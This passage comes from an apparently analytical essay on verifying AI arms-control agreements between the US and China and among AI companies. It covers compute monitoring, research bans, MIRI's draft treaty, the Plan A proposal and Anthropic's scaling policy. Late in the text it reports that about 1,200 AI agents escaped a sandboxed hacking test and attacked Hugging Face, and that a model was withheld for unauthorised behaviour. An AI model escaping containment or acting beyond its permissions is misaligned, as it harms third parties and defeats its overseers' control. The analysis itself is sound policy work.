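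Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10,000-chip threshold rests on a single open study and that intelligence agencies may do better. They are even less certain about what a government could achieve through concealment.

### Which permitted gains would inspectors see?

Monitoring can help when a compliant party gains relative capability if it gives the other side time to prepare, as the published centrifuge schedule did in the Iran deal. How much warning it gives depends on how the party makes that gain.

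| Permitted gain | What inspectors would probably see |
|---|---|
| Larger chip stock | Most of it, from declarations and production records |
| More compute in use | Total activity on declared chips, but not its value |
| Better algorithms | Little, unless they may read code or test models |
| Diffusion | Little, though companies can look for suspicious use of their models |
| Wider use | Very little, especially in armed forces |
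| Help from outside states | Some chip shipments, but little of the work done abroad |

Chip stocks are the most visible item, which is useful because a state needs less time to catch up as its stock grows. But a chip count can also be falsely reassuring, because it would not change if one state's training methods improved faster than the other's.

### Could inspectors police research?

An agreement could try to close this gap by restricting AI research itself, so that some improvements in algorithms would count as violations. Scher listed 28 mechanisms for verifying such a restriction, without deciding which research governments should ban. The paper recommends whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as the best ways to find secret projects. It suggests modelling a whistleblower programme on the American financial regulator's, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

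Declared laboratories would face closer supervision. AI systems could read all of the laboratories' code and report only suspected violations. Inspectors could also review large training runs for unfamiliar methods. This might catch a secret project that developed an idea on a small hidden cluster and then tried to scale it up on a monitored one.

Human auditors could work inside the laboratories, much as the US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at every American nuclear power plant. Such auditors would be hard to recruit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

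Scher concedes that these mechanisms would miss a lot. Eight H100s were enough for about half the innovations in Barnett's study, and a cluster that small is effectively undetectable. Testing a laboratory's models might reveal an unexplained improvement, but only if inspectors could obtain the models, and current tests can't provide definitive evidence. The hardest problem is secret data centres, and it would get worse if AI systems learned to do most research themselves, because a secret project would then need few human experts, the people most likely to reveal it.

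Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would withdraw. Scher calls this guess speculative, but if it is roughly right, the ban might achieve more than the inspectors. The ban offers less reassurance about a secret government project, because the government could protect its own researchers from prosecution.

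### Why can proving compliance help a rival?

An auditor who reads a laboratory's code to check for forbidden methods also sees the permitted ones. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this kind of exposure helps explain why arms control is so rare. A state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in a crisis or a war. Even if two governments both want a limit, any inspection strict enough to reassure one may endanger the other. The problem is worst when satellites aren't enough and inspectors must enter buildings that house both permitted and forbidden work.

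SALT I fits this account, although one case can't prove it. The agreement limited silos, which satellites could count, but not the warheads inside them. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) explains that warheads are harder to check because inspectors must become confident that an object is a real warhead without learning secret details of its design. Researchers are still working on ways to do this.

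Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compared technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and how deeply the technology is embedded in civilian industry. Missile silos are easy to recognise and have little to do with ordinary business. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain trade secrets. The treaty banning biological weapons still has no permanent inspection system, and Daley notes that disputes over biodefence and export controls also contributed to its absence.

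AI falls somewhere in between. A large cluster is easy to spot, but the same chips may serve customers, intelligence agencies and military programmes. An inspector checking the size of one training run could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises training.

A party can therefore give its rival a permitted gain by proving its own compliance. Gan's equation gives a rough idea of the gain's size. If inspections doubled the rate at which the follower absorbed the leader's methods, the follower's catch-up time at the start of a pause would fall from 12 months to about nine. Inspections meant to protect the leader would then shorten its response window by about three months. This loss would be in addition to the burden of monitoring, which already uses up more than half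 of what each country gains from a pause in Gan's main example. The follower has reason to worry too, since a complete list of its data centres would help anyone planning to sabotage them.

Some proposals would let rivals learn a good deal about each other. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, the technical body would pass all the information it received or generated to both the United States and China. Each country could then reach its own conclusions without trusting the inspectors, but it would also receive whatever they had learned about the other.

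### Does better monitoring make the problem worse?

Better technology can ease this trade-off, as satellites did for missile silos. Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, argues that it can also make the trade-off worse. Software that finds a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from data that looks harmless. A series of reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. The reports might reveal when the next model is due if they are combined with satellite images, power data and hiring records. Governments must also consider what future AI systems could infer from data that a rival stores today.

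Better verification software can make an agreement harder to reach if it also reveals a laboratory's plans. Suppose that daily totals of chip use give inspectors a 60% chance of catching a forbidden run. New software raises this to 80%, but it also lets the rival government work out the laboratory's research schedule. The laboratory's government responds by releasing only monthly totals, and the chance of detection falls to 50%. The rival government is now less confident than it was before the new software, so it asks to send inspectors into the building, which increases the fear of spying.

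The example shows how such a loop could arise but not how likely it is, and Daley offers no measurements of it. If the government in the example had kept releasing daily totals, the software would have improved the agreement. The outcome depends on whether a new tool helps more with catching violations or with learning secrets, and on how much each government fears that the tool will be used to learn its secrets.

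Daley's main remedy is *filterability*. Inspectors would design the monitoring to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected party could check what the inspectors had collected, kept and passed on. He says it is still conjecture whether this could work for frontier AI against a hostile state.

Cryptography is one way to build such a filter. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a laboratory might prove that a run stayed below 10²⁴ operations without showing its code or data. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledge that such proofs still require too much computation for all but narrow uses in AI.

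They favour flexHEG, a design that Ammann helped to develop. A secure processor would monitor the information entering and leaving each AI chip and block forbidden work without sending details to outsiders. Because the check would happen locally, a rival would have much less data to analyse, which could stop Daley's loop near its start. Ansari classes the design as needing more research, and its developers expect that making it physically secure could take several years.

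Even a perfect proof can reveal information. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (2026) warns that the public claim may be specific enough to identify the secret system. For example, a proof that a company followed a very detailed rule about training would reveal to a rival how the company trains. Daley adds that safeguards on inspection data can't limit what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

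Because these methods reveal only compliance, they protect each party's secrets but also hide how good its algorithms have become, and so how much relative capability it has gained within the limits. A government that wanted early warning of such gains would have to ask for more than proof of compliance, and would probably have to offer the same in return.

### Three inspections or seven?

Even if both governments agreed on the methods, they would still have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so some suspicious tremors would need on-site inspections, which also created opportunities for spying. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Daley points out that both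 numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should tolerate, and that neither came from a technical expert.

Science could help calculate the chance of detecting a secret test, but it couldn't settle how high that chance needed to be. Suppose there were 50 suspicious tremors a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random and recognised any test they visited. Three inspections would have a 28% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 55% chance. Under Gan's assumptions, a 32% chance of catching a breakout in time is enough to deter one, so a government that reasoned this way might reject three inspections and accept seven. A government that feared even one undetected test would reject both.

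Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, which describes how politicians used real uncertainties for their own purposes. A country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large enough cavity. Opponents of a ban stressed the assumptions under which this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be in practice and the consequences of being caught. The negotiators never resolved this disagreement. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, so both countries could keep improving their weapons without breaking it.

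A compute cap would lead to similar arguments about how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to find, how reliably and how soon. If they find it only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the warning comes too late. Opponents could accurately cite the figure of 116% from Kimpson and colleagues' study to argue that power meters are useless, and supporters could just as accurately cite 5.9% from the same study to argue that they work well.

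Daley recommends that scientists from both countries test methods together before their governments commit to positions. An international Group of Scientific Experts did this for nuclear testing, and negotiators later used its ideas in the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. The group's work took two decades, whereas Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of six to 24 months.

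## Could an AI agreement offset these gains, and would both sides sign it?

Inspectors can report some of a rival's permitted gains, but only the terms of an agreement can prevent or offset them. Two proposals are detailed enough to show how their terms would affect the balance between the United States and China. One would freeze AI capability until superintelligence was safe to build, and the other would let capability rise slowly, at the same pace for everyone.

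### A freeze at equal thresholds

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers fear that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The draft sets the same limits for every country.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| New training run above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
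| Further training of an older model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Permitted run above 10²² operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it beforehand |
| Run below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only at declared, monitored sites |

MIRI estimates that 16 H100s would take about a week to do 10²² operations, the lower threshold, and two years to do 10²⁴, the level at which the ban starts. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore easily reach the lower threshold but would need far longer to reach the ban.

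MIRI deliberately set the ban below the training compute of the best current models. Developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above that limit by mid-2025, and people could keep using them. MIRI concedes that the deal "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", but the United States would mostly be giving up the chance to extend its lead. American companies would keep their existing models, while no Chinese company could train an equally large one. China could still improve openly released models with up to 10²³ operations per run, and use them more widely.

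The draft also restricts research, because MIRI expects that better algorithms would otherwise undermine the thresholds. Any run above 10²² operations could use only methods on an approved list, and the developer would have to show inspectors all its training code and data. Inspectors couldn't copy or remove the data, but they might remember useful ideas. Either country's inspectors could also withhold approval, so a government could hold back a rival's permitted research without breaking a rule, although the rival could do the same in return.

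The head of the treaty's technical body could change the thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto.

Suppose A learns to do with 10²⁴ operations what used to take 3 × 10²⁴, and the technical body cuts the cap by two thirds. If A refuses to extend the cut, the old cap returns after a month, so the party that gained under the limit would decide whether to keep its gain. But neither government would be likely to sign without this veto, since its rival might use a threshold change to weaken it. MIRI's proposal therefore relies mainly on its research ban to protect against such a gain, and the last section showed that the ban would be hard to verify.

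The draft has no expiry date. MIRI wants the halt to last until researchers can build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. This avoids the sunset clauses that Netanyahu attacked in the Iran deal, but gains that inspectors can't detect would also have much longer to accumulate.

### A ceiling that rises for both

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, released in July 2026, argues that people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the plan's scenario, the delay lasts from 2030 to 2040.

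*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by the blogger Scott Alexander, explains how the two countries would get there. Alexander contributed some of the plan's text, but the opinions in the post are his own. The governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips and locate an estimated 98.5% of existing ones. They would move these to data centres that each side could audit. Companies would keep training models under a capability ceiling, which both countries would raise at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s they would pause at about the level of the best human experts and use those models to work on making superintelligence safe.

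Most progress would come from more computing power, since the participating governments would decide which of the published algorithms were too dangerous to use.

Under Plan A, the United States would go from having ten times China's compute to having 1.75 times as much by 2040, based on the shares in Forethought's post. World compute would grow roughly 10,000-fold over the same period, so American compute would still grow about 4,400-fold and Chinese compute about 25,000-fold.

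Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, considers this spread partly a benefit. He wrote in a reply under *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that having frontier AI in more companies and countries would make it harder for anyone to abuse power over the technology.

In Forethought's post, Tom Davidson says his two big worries about Plan A are the growing stock of compute and the strengthening of China. If the deal collapsed and neither side destroyed the other's data centres, China would enter the race in a much stronger position than it has today. Even if the data centres were destroyed, China would keep its gains in algorithms and probably in chip technology. Davidson still thinks the plan would reduce the risk of AI takeover by much more than it would raise the risk of Chinese dominance, but he would like versions that preserve more of the present balance.

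### What could the terms offset?

Negotiators could add terms to either proposal to offset particular gains. Each term would probably start a new argument.

| Term | Gain it addresses | New dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio of compute | One side's faster chip growth | Which baseline to use, and whose chips count |
| Cap that falls as methods improve | Better algorithms | How fast methods are improving |
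| Published research | Secret algorithms | Whether the leader is giving away its lead |
| Limit on chip growth | Shorter catch-up time | Lost civilian uses, and a frozen ranking |
| Scheduled reviews | Gains nobody foresaw | Whether the party that gained must give anything up |
| Shared benefits | Wider use of AI | Whether equal access means equal benefit |
| Reversal of gains | Chips added under the deal | Who decides that the deal is over |

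A fixed ratio of American to Chinese AI compute would resemble the battleship limits of 1922. The main difficulty is that estimates of the present ratio differ widely. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives the United States about 75% of the world's AI compute and China 15%, or five to one. The pre-deal shares in Plan A imply ten to one, and 80,000 Hours estimated 16 to one. If the United States had 16 million H100-equivalents, China could have 3.2 million under the first ratio and one million under the last.

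Part of the disagreement is about which chips count towards each country's share. A Carnegie Endowment report by Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were on American soil in May 2025. That figure is based on location, and Chinese companies rent many of their chips in other countries. Beijing would want those servers counted towards another country's share, while Washington would want them counted towards China's. Both governments would also have a reason to build quickly before negotiators measured the baseline.

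Even an agreed ratio wouldn't protect the response window, which shrinks in Gan's model although both countries' chip stocks grow at the same rate. Capping the total number of chips would address this directly. By Gan's equation, freezing both stocks on the first day would raise the catch-up time from 12 months to about 15 and keep it there, provided the follower's methods didn't improve. MIRI also considered dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to build what a breakout requires. It chose to leave the chips in use because people benefit from current models, and hoped that good verification would make up for the shorter warning.

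In a discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one contributor to Plan A preferred to restrict the supply of compute and let algorithms improve, and thought this alone might gain 15 to 30 years. Davidson argues that the same approach keeps more options open, because governments can add chips later but will be very reluctant to destroy enormous data centres once they have built them.

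Such a limit would be expensive for the United States, where the largest technology companies were due to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in a single year, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. A freeze would also preserve today's ranking, and at ten to one it would leave China further behind in chips than Japan was in battleships. China accepted nothing like this in the September or November talks.

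The obvious way to offset better algorithms is to lower the compute cap over time. MIRI uses the common estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a cap of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10²² after three years to keep permitted models at the same level of capability. The largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored would have to shrink from 16 H100s to less than one. After that, inspectors would have to monitor powerful home computers, which MIRI considers both wrong and impractical. This problem is its main argument for restricting research.

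Negotiators would also have to agree on how fast methods improve. If they improve twofold a year, the cap should be 1.25 × 10²³ after three years, but if they improve 16-fold a year, it should be 2.4 × 10²⁰. Earlier estimates covered that range, so each government could cite a credible study for the rate it preferred.

The treaty could at least change what happens when the two governments disagree. Under MIRI's draft, a lower cap lapses unless both governments approve it. If the cap instead fell every year unless both agreed to keep it, the party that had gained could not block a reduction alone. The clause that restored UN sanctions on Iran by default worked in a similar way.

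However, a common falling cap would stop both sides from advancing but wouldn't correct a relative gain by one of them. In the earlier example, A's methods improve threefold a year and B's twofold. If the cap falls threefold a year, A's best permitted model stays at its original level and B's gets worse. After three years A is ahead by a factor of 3.4, the same lead it would have under a constant cap. To remove this advantage, the treaty would have to give A a lower cap than B. That would penalize A for good research, and B would need to know how good A's methods were.

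Publishing research would remove the advantage more simply. If B could use A's methods on the day A found them, neither would gain on the other through algorithms. But a leader that discovers more than its rival would give away more than it received. Publishing could also leave the participating governments with a growing stock of methods that they had all agreed not to use. According to Forethought, a country that broke the deal could gain a large advantage almost at once by using them.

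One critic in the discussion under the announcement proposed the opposite policy: limiting advanced AI knowledge to researchers with security clearances, and placing Chinese officials and researchers permanently in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient algorithm and could each run it in secret. A Plan A author was open to stricter secrecy if governments wanted it, but thought it would make the risks harder for the public to judge. The two policies differ mainly in what everyone else learns. Their effects on the balance between the two countries are fairly similar, because each side sees the other's methods under both.

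Reviews could reveal gains that nobody had predicted. Britain, Japan and the United States needed eight years to extend their naval limits to cruisers, which would be far too slow for an AI agreement. In Gan's main example, the response window would be more than three months shorter by the first annual review. More frequent reviews would help only if they could change the terms. The commitment problem arises here too, because a party that has grown stronger since signing has little reason to give up its gain and may use a review to ask for more.

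Shared benefits are meant to make all sides want the deal to continue. Under Plan A, the new models would be available worldwide, and other countries would get data centres and a share of the wealth AI created. MIRI similarly suggests offering reluctant countries access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

Equal access to models wouldn't guarantee equal growth. Alexander gives an example in which AI lets the American economy grow by 150% a year and China's by 100%. If the two economies started equal, America's would be about nine times as large as China's after ten years. China would be about a thousand times richer than when it started, but it might still be at America's mercy. Plan A would confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties monitored. Governments would then have to negotiate how fast each other's economies could grow, which would probably be harder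 to negotiate than training compute.

If the deal failed, the last step would be to reverse the gains. Under Plan A, both sides would destroy data centres, which would roughly restore the old compute ratio but not undo gains in algorithms.

Gains from chip stocks are the easiest to offset, because governments can count chips, freeze their number or destroy them. Negotiators have far fewer options for gains from better algorithms and from using AI. Their main options are to share what one side learns or to try to stop both sides from learning it.

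### Who gains from a slowdown?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that Beijing would benefit from a slowdown because it is behind. A follower can catch up while the leader stands still, and a ceiling on capability would stop the leader from pulling away again. Alexander agrees that China would benefit but counts this in Plan A's favour. In his view, China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position and give the United States something to offer.

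The American AI company Anthropic argues in a policy essay that the United States should stay ahead in AI. The essay is about American leadership in 2028, by which time Anthropic expects transformative AI systems to exist. It calls access to chips the most important ingredient in AI development and says export controls have been very successful. In its view, Chinese models are close to American ones only because Chinese laboratories have talent, exploit loopholes in the controls, and use large-scale distillation. It also argues that China is most likely to engage seriously on AI safety if the United States keeps its lead.

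If Anthropic is right, better enforcement could widen the gap before 2028, and an early slowdown would give up an advantage just as it became valuable. But Anthropic would profit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, so it isn't a neutral judge. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call the American lead in compute fragile, because power shortages, permits and political opposition are slowing construction in the United States while China mobilises to catch up. If the American government expected its share to shrink anyway, it might do better to sign early and fix the ratio while it was still favourable.

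Beijing has different reasons to refuse. Friedman argues that the Communist Party considers technological self-reliance essential to its own security, economic growth and the armed forces. Even if Chinese leaders fully understood the dangers of superintelligence, they might prefer a weaker AI industry they controlled to a stronger international one that exposed their research and limited their military. They would see terms that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment. This is an outsider's reading of Chinese interests, but it fits the public complaints of China's commerce ministry and Cui Fan mentioned earlier.

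Kyle Chan told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy, from factories to hospitals, rather than pursue artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. If he is right, a cap on frontier training would hinder China less than the United States, and China could keep gaining by using permitted models more widely. But a government that expects only modest gains from frontier AI would also see less danger in it, and so have less reason to let American inspectors into its data centres.

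*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also questions whether fear of falling behind would bring China into the deal. It puts the American lead at perhaps eight months. The fear would be enough only if that lead lasted, was long enough to give the United States dominance, and Chinese leaders believed both. The essay treats all three conditions as uncertain. If they were independent and each had an even chance of being met, all three would hold one time in eight. They are probably not independent, since a lead that kept growing would be easier to notice.

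Kokotajlo partly agreed. He wrote that China would have less reason to want a deal if it caught up, or if it didn't realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal, but that its catching up would give the United States more reason to want one. In general, he wrote, the party falling behind has more reason to sign than the party in the lead.

His answer shows that Washington and Beijing could each become interested in an agreement, though not necessarily at the same time. Anthropic's strategy has the same problem, because a longer American lead might make China more willing to negotiate but would make the United States less willing to accept equal terms. The best time to sign may be when both governments are unsure who is falling behind, because each can then see the deal as protection against losing.

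### Could one deal suit both capitals?

Friedman thinks there may be no terms that both the United States and China would accept. Plan A would attract Beijing with access to algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier, but these are the concessions most likely to make Washington refuse. A deal that protected the American lead would be easier for Washington to accept and harder for Beijing. He argues that verification can't solve this because it only shows whether the parties are keeping terms that one of them may not want.

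Whether any split of control over the future would satisfy both governments depends on how dangerous each thinks a race would be. Suppose both expect that, if the world survives a race, the United States will have 70% of control and China 30%. Both think the world has a 60% chance of surviving a race and a 90% chance of surviving under a deal. Racing then gives the United States an expected share of 0.6 × 70%, or 42%, and China 0.6 × 30%, or 18%. To do as well under a deal, the United States would need at least 42 ÷ 0.9, or about 47%, of control, and China at least 18 ÷ 0.9, or 20%. Any American share between 47% and 80% would therefore satisfy both.

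Now suppose both governments are more confident, with the United States expecting 80% of control from a race and China expecting 50%. If neither thinks a race is more dangerous than a deal, their demands add up to 130%, and no division can satisfy both. If both think a race is more dangerous, each will accept a smaller share. With a 90% chance of survival under a deal, their demands fit within 100% only if they put the chance of surviving a race at 69% or lower.

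These invented numbers illustrate the disagreement between Friedman and the AI Futures Project. According to Friedman, the project's answers to common questions suggest that China's leaders don't yet appreciate the importance of superintelligence but will once the stakes are clear. In the example, that change of mind would create room for a deal. Friedman objects that the project treats a difference of interests as a lack of information. Both could be partly right, since governments that feared a race would accept smaller shares but would still disagree over how to divide the benefits.

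Permitted gains could also destroy a deal that once suited both sides. Suppose the first deal gave China 25% of control, slightly more than the 20% it needed to prefer the deal to a race. Over several years China gains ground while obeying every rule, until it would expect half of control in a race. It now needs 33%, so it asks for better terms. The United States can agree and give up part of its own share, or refuse and risk a race. Friedman similarly writes that monitoring doesn't give a state a reason to keep accepting an agreement as relative power changes.

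He also sees obstacles within each country. An American president can't simply order a deal like this, because companies own the data centres, Congress controls spending, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. China can direct its companies more easily but is poorly suited to independent audits and truthful disclosure about military work. He argues that Plan A in effect gives each country the strengths of both. Alexander concedes part of this, acknowledging that the scenario assumes a wise American government even though its authors tried to make every other country behave realistically.

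The team behind the plan doesn't expect governments to adopt it. Friedman reports that its members individually put the chance at 3% to 15%, and that their analysis gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. These figures imply a 2% to 8% chance that governments will adopt the deal and keep it in good order for a decade. MIRI likewise says that the political will for its draft doesn't yet exist. Such low odds make it risky to rely on either plan, though they don't show that either is a bad one.

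### Who would settle a disagreement?

Even governments that wanted the same deal would need a way to interpret it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A describes in detail how countries could watch and punish each other, but not how they would decide what to allow. In the plan's example of AI that learns on the job, the two presidents use bargaining and threats to settle whether to allow it. The plan predicts that a practice will be banned everywhere once most nations, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe.

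The essay argues that this defeats much of the purpose of an agreement, which is to limit what the parties can bargain over. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a disputes procedure meant to stop power alone from deciding the outcome. Without something similar, a government would have to put much of its economy within a rival's reach before knowing how the two would settle a dispute. The critic doubts that the gap is an oversight. If only the United States and China vote, nobody can break a tie. If other countries vote too, each of the two will fear that they will side with its rival.

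Kokotajlo defended his team's choice to leave this open, but invited critics to propose a better international system and said he would gladly adopt one that worked. He argued that even with little structure, governments that could see each other's research and threaten each other's compute would be better off than they are now. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a reply to another critic, the project also stressed that its deal would not create a central planner with authority over AI worldwide.

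The critic answered that the missing procedure would discourage governments from signing. In the critic's view, they would face a definite danger from the first day, by giving a rival power over their economies, in order to guard against an uncertain danger from AI.

MIRI's draft does have a procedure, but it might not work better. The council decides by consensus, so if the United States and China disagree about a threshold, the existing one stays. At least both would know the outcome in advance. Under Plan A, the outcome would depend on which government was stronger at the time, so a permitted gain could give a country more influence over the rules as well as more capability. Under MIRI's draft, the gain would bring no extra votes, but the country could veto any change that would take the gain away.

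Friedman would start with much smaller obligations. He suggests notifications between governments, limited access to declared civilian clusters, common tests for specific dangerous capabilities, and some relief from export controls in return for compliance. Governments could reverse these concessions, withdraw after a notice period, and take disputes to a third party. MIRI also proposes reaching its treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures.

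Small steps would reduce how much either side could lose to a rival's gains before withdrawing. It would also be easier to find an arbitrator for a dispute over a late notification than for one over a ban on a promising line of research. But such narrow obligations would leave open nearly every way to gain capability without breaking the agreement, and the two countries would keep racing while they learned to trust the procedure.

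## Does the same problem arise between AI companies?

AI companies could also agree to limits among themselves, or accept them from a regulator. Under a shared limit, a company could gain on its rivals in most of the ways a state could, such as by finding better training methods, buying more chips, learning from a competitor's models or selling its own more widely. But companies are subject to a government, lose staff to each other and depend on customers, so these gains have different consequences.

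The US government could impose a limit on every American developer and punish any that broke it, whereas states have to rely on each other's promises. A developer could still gain by improving in ways the law left open, but Congress could then change the law without that developer's consent. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a government that gained in the same way could veto a change to close the gap.

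Methods probably spread faster between companies than between rival states, because researchers change jobs. In the earlier example, if a competitor copied A's methods after three months instead of a year, A's advantage would level off at a factor of about 1.3 instead of three. Safety practices can spread in a similar way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

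Customers can leave within weeks. If a developer held back a model for six weeks and lost 5% of its remaining customers each week, about 26% would be gone by the end of the delay. Revenue pays for chips, so even a short delay could have lasting effects. But customers can come back just as quickly, and a delay in training doesn't change what they can buy until months later.

### When does Anthropic promise to pause?

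In the early versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks introduced in 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that Anthropic can't commit to following the recommendations alone.

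An appendix describes when Anthropic will still delay. It covers "highly capable" models, meaning those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. But this commitment holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The table shows how it combines with a second commitment, which depends on competitors' safety measures.

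| Anthropic's position | Safety of competitors with such models | Does the policy commit Anthropic to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly ahead | No competitor is close to having one | Yes, while the lead is significant |
| Not clearly ahead | Strong at all of them | Yes, until its own measures are as good |
| Not clearly ahead | Weak or unknown at one or more | No |

Suppose Anthropic leads by six months, needs five months to make a model safe, and considers a lead under three months insignificant. If its lead shrinks by a month for every month it waits, the commitment lapses after three months with two months of work left. Competitors could end the delay by making progress, without breaking any rule. The appendix gives no figure for a significant lead, and Anthropic itself decides whether its lead is significant.

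Anthropic's reason is what it calls a collective action problem. The total risk depends on every developer, so if a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

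In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund called the revision the policy's most significant so far. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic author who took much of the responsibility for the change argued that the old pledge had never been as firm as it looked, because Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. The author accepted that the company was to blame for making the pledge seem binding. A critic in the comments replied that Anthropic could have written a conditional policy from the start, and that the change to one was "massive".

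The critic has a point even if the author is right about the old text. Even when a company is allowed to revise its pledge, doing so publicly hurts its reputation. Under version 3.0, Anthropic could avoid that harm and continue development when a less careful competitor is close behind, which is when it would be most tempted to continue. In its notes on version 3.1, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it can still pause development even when the policy doesn't require it.

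### What did restraint cost in 2026?

Several companies held back in 2026, mostly after an incident in July. During a test of hacking skills, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped their isolated environment, and hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Axios reported that OpenAI then paused for two weeks some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. In late August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

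AP reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models in late September. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September over safety concerns that its own researchers raised.

On 30 November Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that he might extend the six-week delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

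Meanwhile, competitors kept releasing models. Anthropic updated its leading Mythos and Fable models in the months before its own delay. Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, two days after OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). OpenAI itself began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, AFP reported, about two weeks after it announced its first pause.

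This sequence can't show that any company lost its position through restraint. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model behaved in unauthorised ways. A model with that fault might have driven customers away, so the decision should be compared with releasing the faulty model rather than a sound one. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their training within weeks of each other, so part of any loss may have cancelled out. The effects of a training pause take months to appear in products, and outsiders can't see how good each company's internal models are.

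Amodei wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Yet Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race in September. Both could be true if the company would otherwise have been further ahead, but nobody can observe that. Amodei also has an interest in presenting the delays as a sacrifice.

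Investors seemed untroubled by the November delay. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, eleven days after the company's stock-market debut, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The rise is weak evidence about relative capability, since shareholders care about profits and may value a reputation for caution.

The six-week delay was large by the industry's standards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, but only about an eighth to a quarter of the gap with China. Anthropic was therefore risking its place among American companies much more than the American lead over China.

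Anthropic may also have gained something from the delay. It is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. It has set up restricted computing clusters that make its models harder to steal, and it plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. If these measures work, competitors will learn less from Anthropic, so the delay could leave it with a later model but better-protected methods.

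### Do the September proposals limit anyone?

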